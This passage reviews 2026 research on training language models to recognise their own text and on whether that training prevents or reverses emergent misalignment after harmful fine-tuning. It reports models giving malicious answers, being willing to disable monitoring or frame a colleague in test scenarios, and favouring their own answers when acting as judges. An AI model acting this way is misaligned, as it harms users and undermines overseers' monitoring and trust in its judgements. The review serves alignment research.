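St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to claim another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen learned to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. This false recognition also transferred to safety-sensitive questions, which were not in Qwen's training. On these, the rate at which Qwen picked GPT-OSS 120B's answer as its own rose by 95 percentage points, from at most 5%.

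Training on authorship also changed how the models judged quality. The models ranked answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test that uses a language model as the judge. After training on pairs of chat answers in a user message, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The models had produced these answers before the training, so better writing cannot explain the rise. Other kinds of training had smaller and less consistent effects, and Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

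Models trained to claim another model's answers as their own also came to prefer those answers. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's 0.33 places higher. The training therefore did more than make the models better at telling styles apart.

These results do not show that the models preferred the text because they believed they had written it. Training repeatedly rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing text in Qwen's style, and this habit could have carried over to the ranking task. A useful control would be to train a model on the same pairs with the same correct answers, but ask "Which did Qwen write?" If its preference for Qwen's text rose just as much, the increase would not depend on the model identifying the text as its own.

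### Recognition training after harmful training

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour to behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. A model trained this way might suggest expired medication to a bored user.

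Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training destabilises a model's usual character and that training in self-recognition can strengthen that character. They tested GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, using training data that expressed unpopular aesthetic tastes or gave risky financial or bad medical advice. A revised version of the paper is titled *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*.

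The recognition training used 2,000 pairs of XSUM summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and taught each model to pick its own. The researchers gave this training either before or after the harmful training. They measured misalignment as the average of four scores: errors on a truthfulness test, harmful answers to eight open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. The last two tests were written scenarios in which the model had no real tools.

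Harmful training reduced self-recognition to near chance in all three models, even though none of the harmful data concerned authorship. Subsequent recognition training largely restored good behaviour in GPT-4.1. Training on aesthetic tastes had raised that model's misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49, and each of four kinds of further training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08: recognition training, and ordinary training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. On Qwen, recognition training was the least effective of the four.

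Reversing the damage therefore doesn't require self-recognition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had already reported that a few hundred benign examples could restore good behaviour. Tagade and colleagues suggest that training on a task helps if the harmful training made the model worse at it. Learning to count words reduced Qwen's misalignment after the aesthetic and financial training, which had impaired its counting, but not after the medical training, which had improved it. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three datasets and one model. Learning to count also reversed much of the misalignment from the financial training, even though that training had impaired counting only slightly.

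### Recognition training before harmful training

The case for recognition training is stronger when the model receives it before the harmful training. Used in that order on GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four methods that reduced all four misalignment scores. Training on correct financial or medical advice made the model less willing to disable monitoring but also less truthful, while general-knowledge training had the opposite effects.

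Recognition training was also the most consistent method on the other two models, though not always the best. It gave Qwen its lowest average misalignment after the aesthetic and financial training. Training on correct advice, which had worked best for repairing Qwen, made the model more vulnerable to the risky financial data. On Seed, recognition training protected best against the aesthetic and medical data, but correct medical advice protected better against the financial data.

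A preliminary control tested whether the format alone could explain the benefit. The models saw pairs of summaries as before but learned to pick the longer one. This barely changed the truthfulness scores of Qwen or Seed, so practice at choosing "1" or "2" is probably not enough to produce the benefit.

The control task, picking the longer summary, doesn't work for GPT-4.1 because its summaries were consistently longer than Claude's. The control and recognition tasks therefore had the same answers, and GPT-4.1 could have learned the recognition task from length alone. Its results are weak evidence that learning about authorship caused the effect.

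In preliminary tests on GPT-4.1 and Qwen, the protection was weaker when recognition training and harmful training used the same system prompt than when they used different ones. If the training had strengthened Qwen's normal identity, using its normal prompt should have increased the protection.

### Random authorship labels

Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same summary pairs with random labels, so that the "correct" answer was the model's own summary only half the time. Adding this training before or after harmful training made Qwen and Seed more misaligned than harmful training alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version of GPT-4.1 that had received both kinds of training, so the researchers could not measure its misalignment.

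This result is better evidence that identity plays a causal role than the drop in self-recognition, which could have been a harmless side effect. But training on random answers may damage a model whatever the question is. To show that confusion about authorship matters, the researchers would need to compare this training with training on random answers to a question such as "Which summary is longer?"

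### How models describe themselves

To measure the stability of a model's identity, Tagade and colleagues asked each version "Who are you?" 50 or 100 times and checked how often it gave the right name or maker. They also used a second model to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped replies whose lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. If a model always describes itself in much the same way, its replies form one group.

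| Model and harmful training | Identified itself correctly | Groups of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, aesthetic tastes | 2% | 73 |
| Qwen, none | 100% | 1 |
| Qwen, aesthetic tastes | 57% | 67 |
| Qwen, financial advice | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen, medical advice | 95% | 10 |
| Seed, none | 100% | 2 |
| Seed, aesthetic tastes | 1% | 86 |
| Seed, financial advice | 32% | 60 |
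| Seed, medical advice | 37% | 44 |

The changes are large, but they may overstate the loss of identity. After the aesthetic training, GPT-4.1 sometimes answered "Who are you?" by saying it loved kazoo orchestras or Minions in tuxedos. It may have learned to answer any question with an odd taste while still retaining the information that it is GPT-4.1. The grouping method would count each new taste as a different identity.

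*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a destabilised character. It had models answer questionnaires in character. After harmful training, their ratings were more extreme, and they varied more when the same character answered the same question again. This suggests that harmful training damages a model's ability to portray characters in general, not only the Assistant.

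Tagade and colleagues also removed identity information from harmful training by leaving out the system prompt beginning "You are Qwen", which Qwen's software normally adds to every training example. This reduced misalignment for all three datasets, and by more than half for the financial one. They conclude that harmful training exploits an established character. However, the prompt was still present during testing, so removing it from training also made training and testing less alike. The bad behaviour may have become attached to whatever text was always present, and an unrelated sentence might have had the same effect.

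In the revised paper, training the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by its misaligned version made it slightly more misaligned than that version, mainly in the scenarios about monitoring and colleagues. Descriptions written by the original GPT-4.1 had no such effect. A false self-description might therefore spread bad behaviour, but models can also pass on traits through text with no obvious connection to those traits, so the content of the descriptions may not have mattered.

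### Harmful models that still identify as aligned

A model can behave badly without changing how it describes itself. GPT-4.1 kept a stable identity after training on insecure code, and Tagade and colleagues found that their methods worked less well on it. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a similar split between behaviour and self-description in Qwen 2.5 32B after six kinds of harmful training.

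Researchers showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Models trained on risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned one 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept the most harmful, these three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

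Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model chose its very harmful answers 99% of the time but chose its harmless ones no more often than chance. The insecure-code model chose its harmless answers 97% of the time and its very harmful ones only 14%. Both models seem to have identified as their own the text that fitted their self-image, much as other models do with the text they judge best.

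*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also found that how models describe themselves depends on their training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.02 to 0.23 after training on insecure code, and to 0.90 after training on incorrect trivia.

These results limit what the "Who are you?" test can show. Tagade and colleagues' financial version of Qwen gave its correct name or maker only 40% of the time and described itself in many different ways, while Weckauff and colleagues' version consistently identified as misaligned. These findings are compatible because a model may be inconsistent about its name but consistent about whether it is good or bad. The insecure-code models show that a model can become misaligned without losing its identity.

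### A less favourable comparison

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (November 2026), He, Jiang and colleagues compared recognition training with other repairs for misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. They then repaired it and tested whether the repair survived three more passes through the insecure code.

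| Repair | Misaligned answers after repair | After more insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition training | 5.2% | 25.7% |
| Secure code | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Examples of safe answers | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The paper's own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover from the opening words of harmful answers. Recognition training gave almost no lasting protection. The original GPT-OSS-20B, with no repair, reached 26.5% after training on the same amount of insecure code.

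Even the initial improvement from recognition training is doubtful. He et al. counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100. Misaligned answers became much rarer after recognition training, but the average score was 63, compared with 66 before the training and 83 for the original model. Many of the other answers must have received middling scores, so the model had not returned to normal.

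The comparison was not a full replication, however. He and colleagues used summaries of only 500 articles, which they say partly explains the poor result. They put the original number at about 10,000, but Tagade and colleagues report 2,000 training pairs. He and colleagues also used insecure code, where Tagade and colleagues' methods worked less well, and tested lasting protection only on a model that was already misaligned.

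### Recognition or consistency

Recognition training may work by making the model's character more consistent, whether or not the model learns to recognise its text. Each example includes the question "Which summary did you write?", and training rewards answers that treat "you" as one particular writer. Training on random labels rewards no consistent answer, and some harmful datasets seem to teach a mixture of characters. This would explain why random labels made misalignment worse and why recognition training worked less well when the model's identity was already intact.

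Another result from Weckauff and colleagues suggests that a model's beliefs about itself don't have to be true to have this effect, and that even opposite beliefs can produce it. They gave misaligned models further training in which the assistant either claimed to be conscious or denied it, and both versions reduced harmful answers by similar amounts. Both presented the assistant as an AI reflecting on its nature, which may have strengthened the ordinary Assistant character. Training the assistant to claim self-awareness did not have the same effect, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

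Tagade and colleagues used correct and random labels, but not consistently false ones, which could help show whether protection depends on a model recognising its own text or only on the labels being consistent. A model would first learn to always claim Claude's summaries as its own, much as GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's answers, and would then receive the harmful training. If the false labels protected it as well as correct ones did, consistency would be enough, but if only correct labels helped, recognising its own text would matter.
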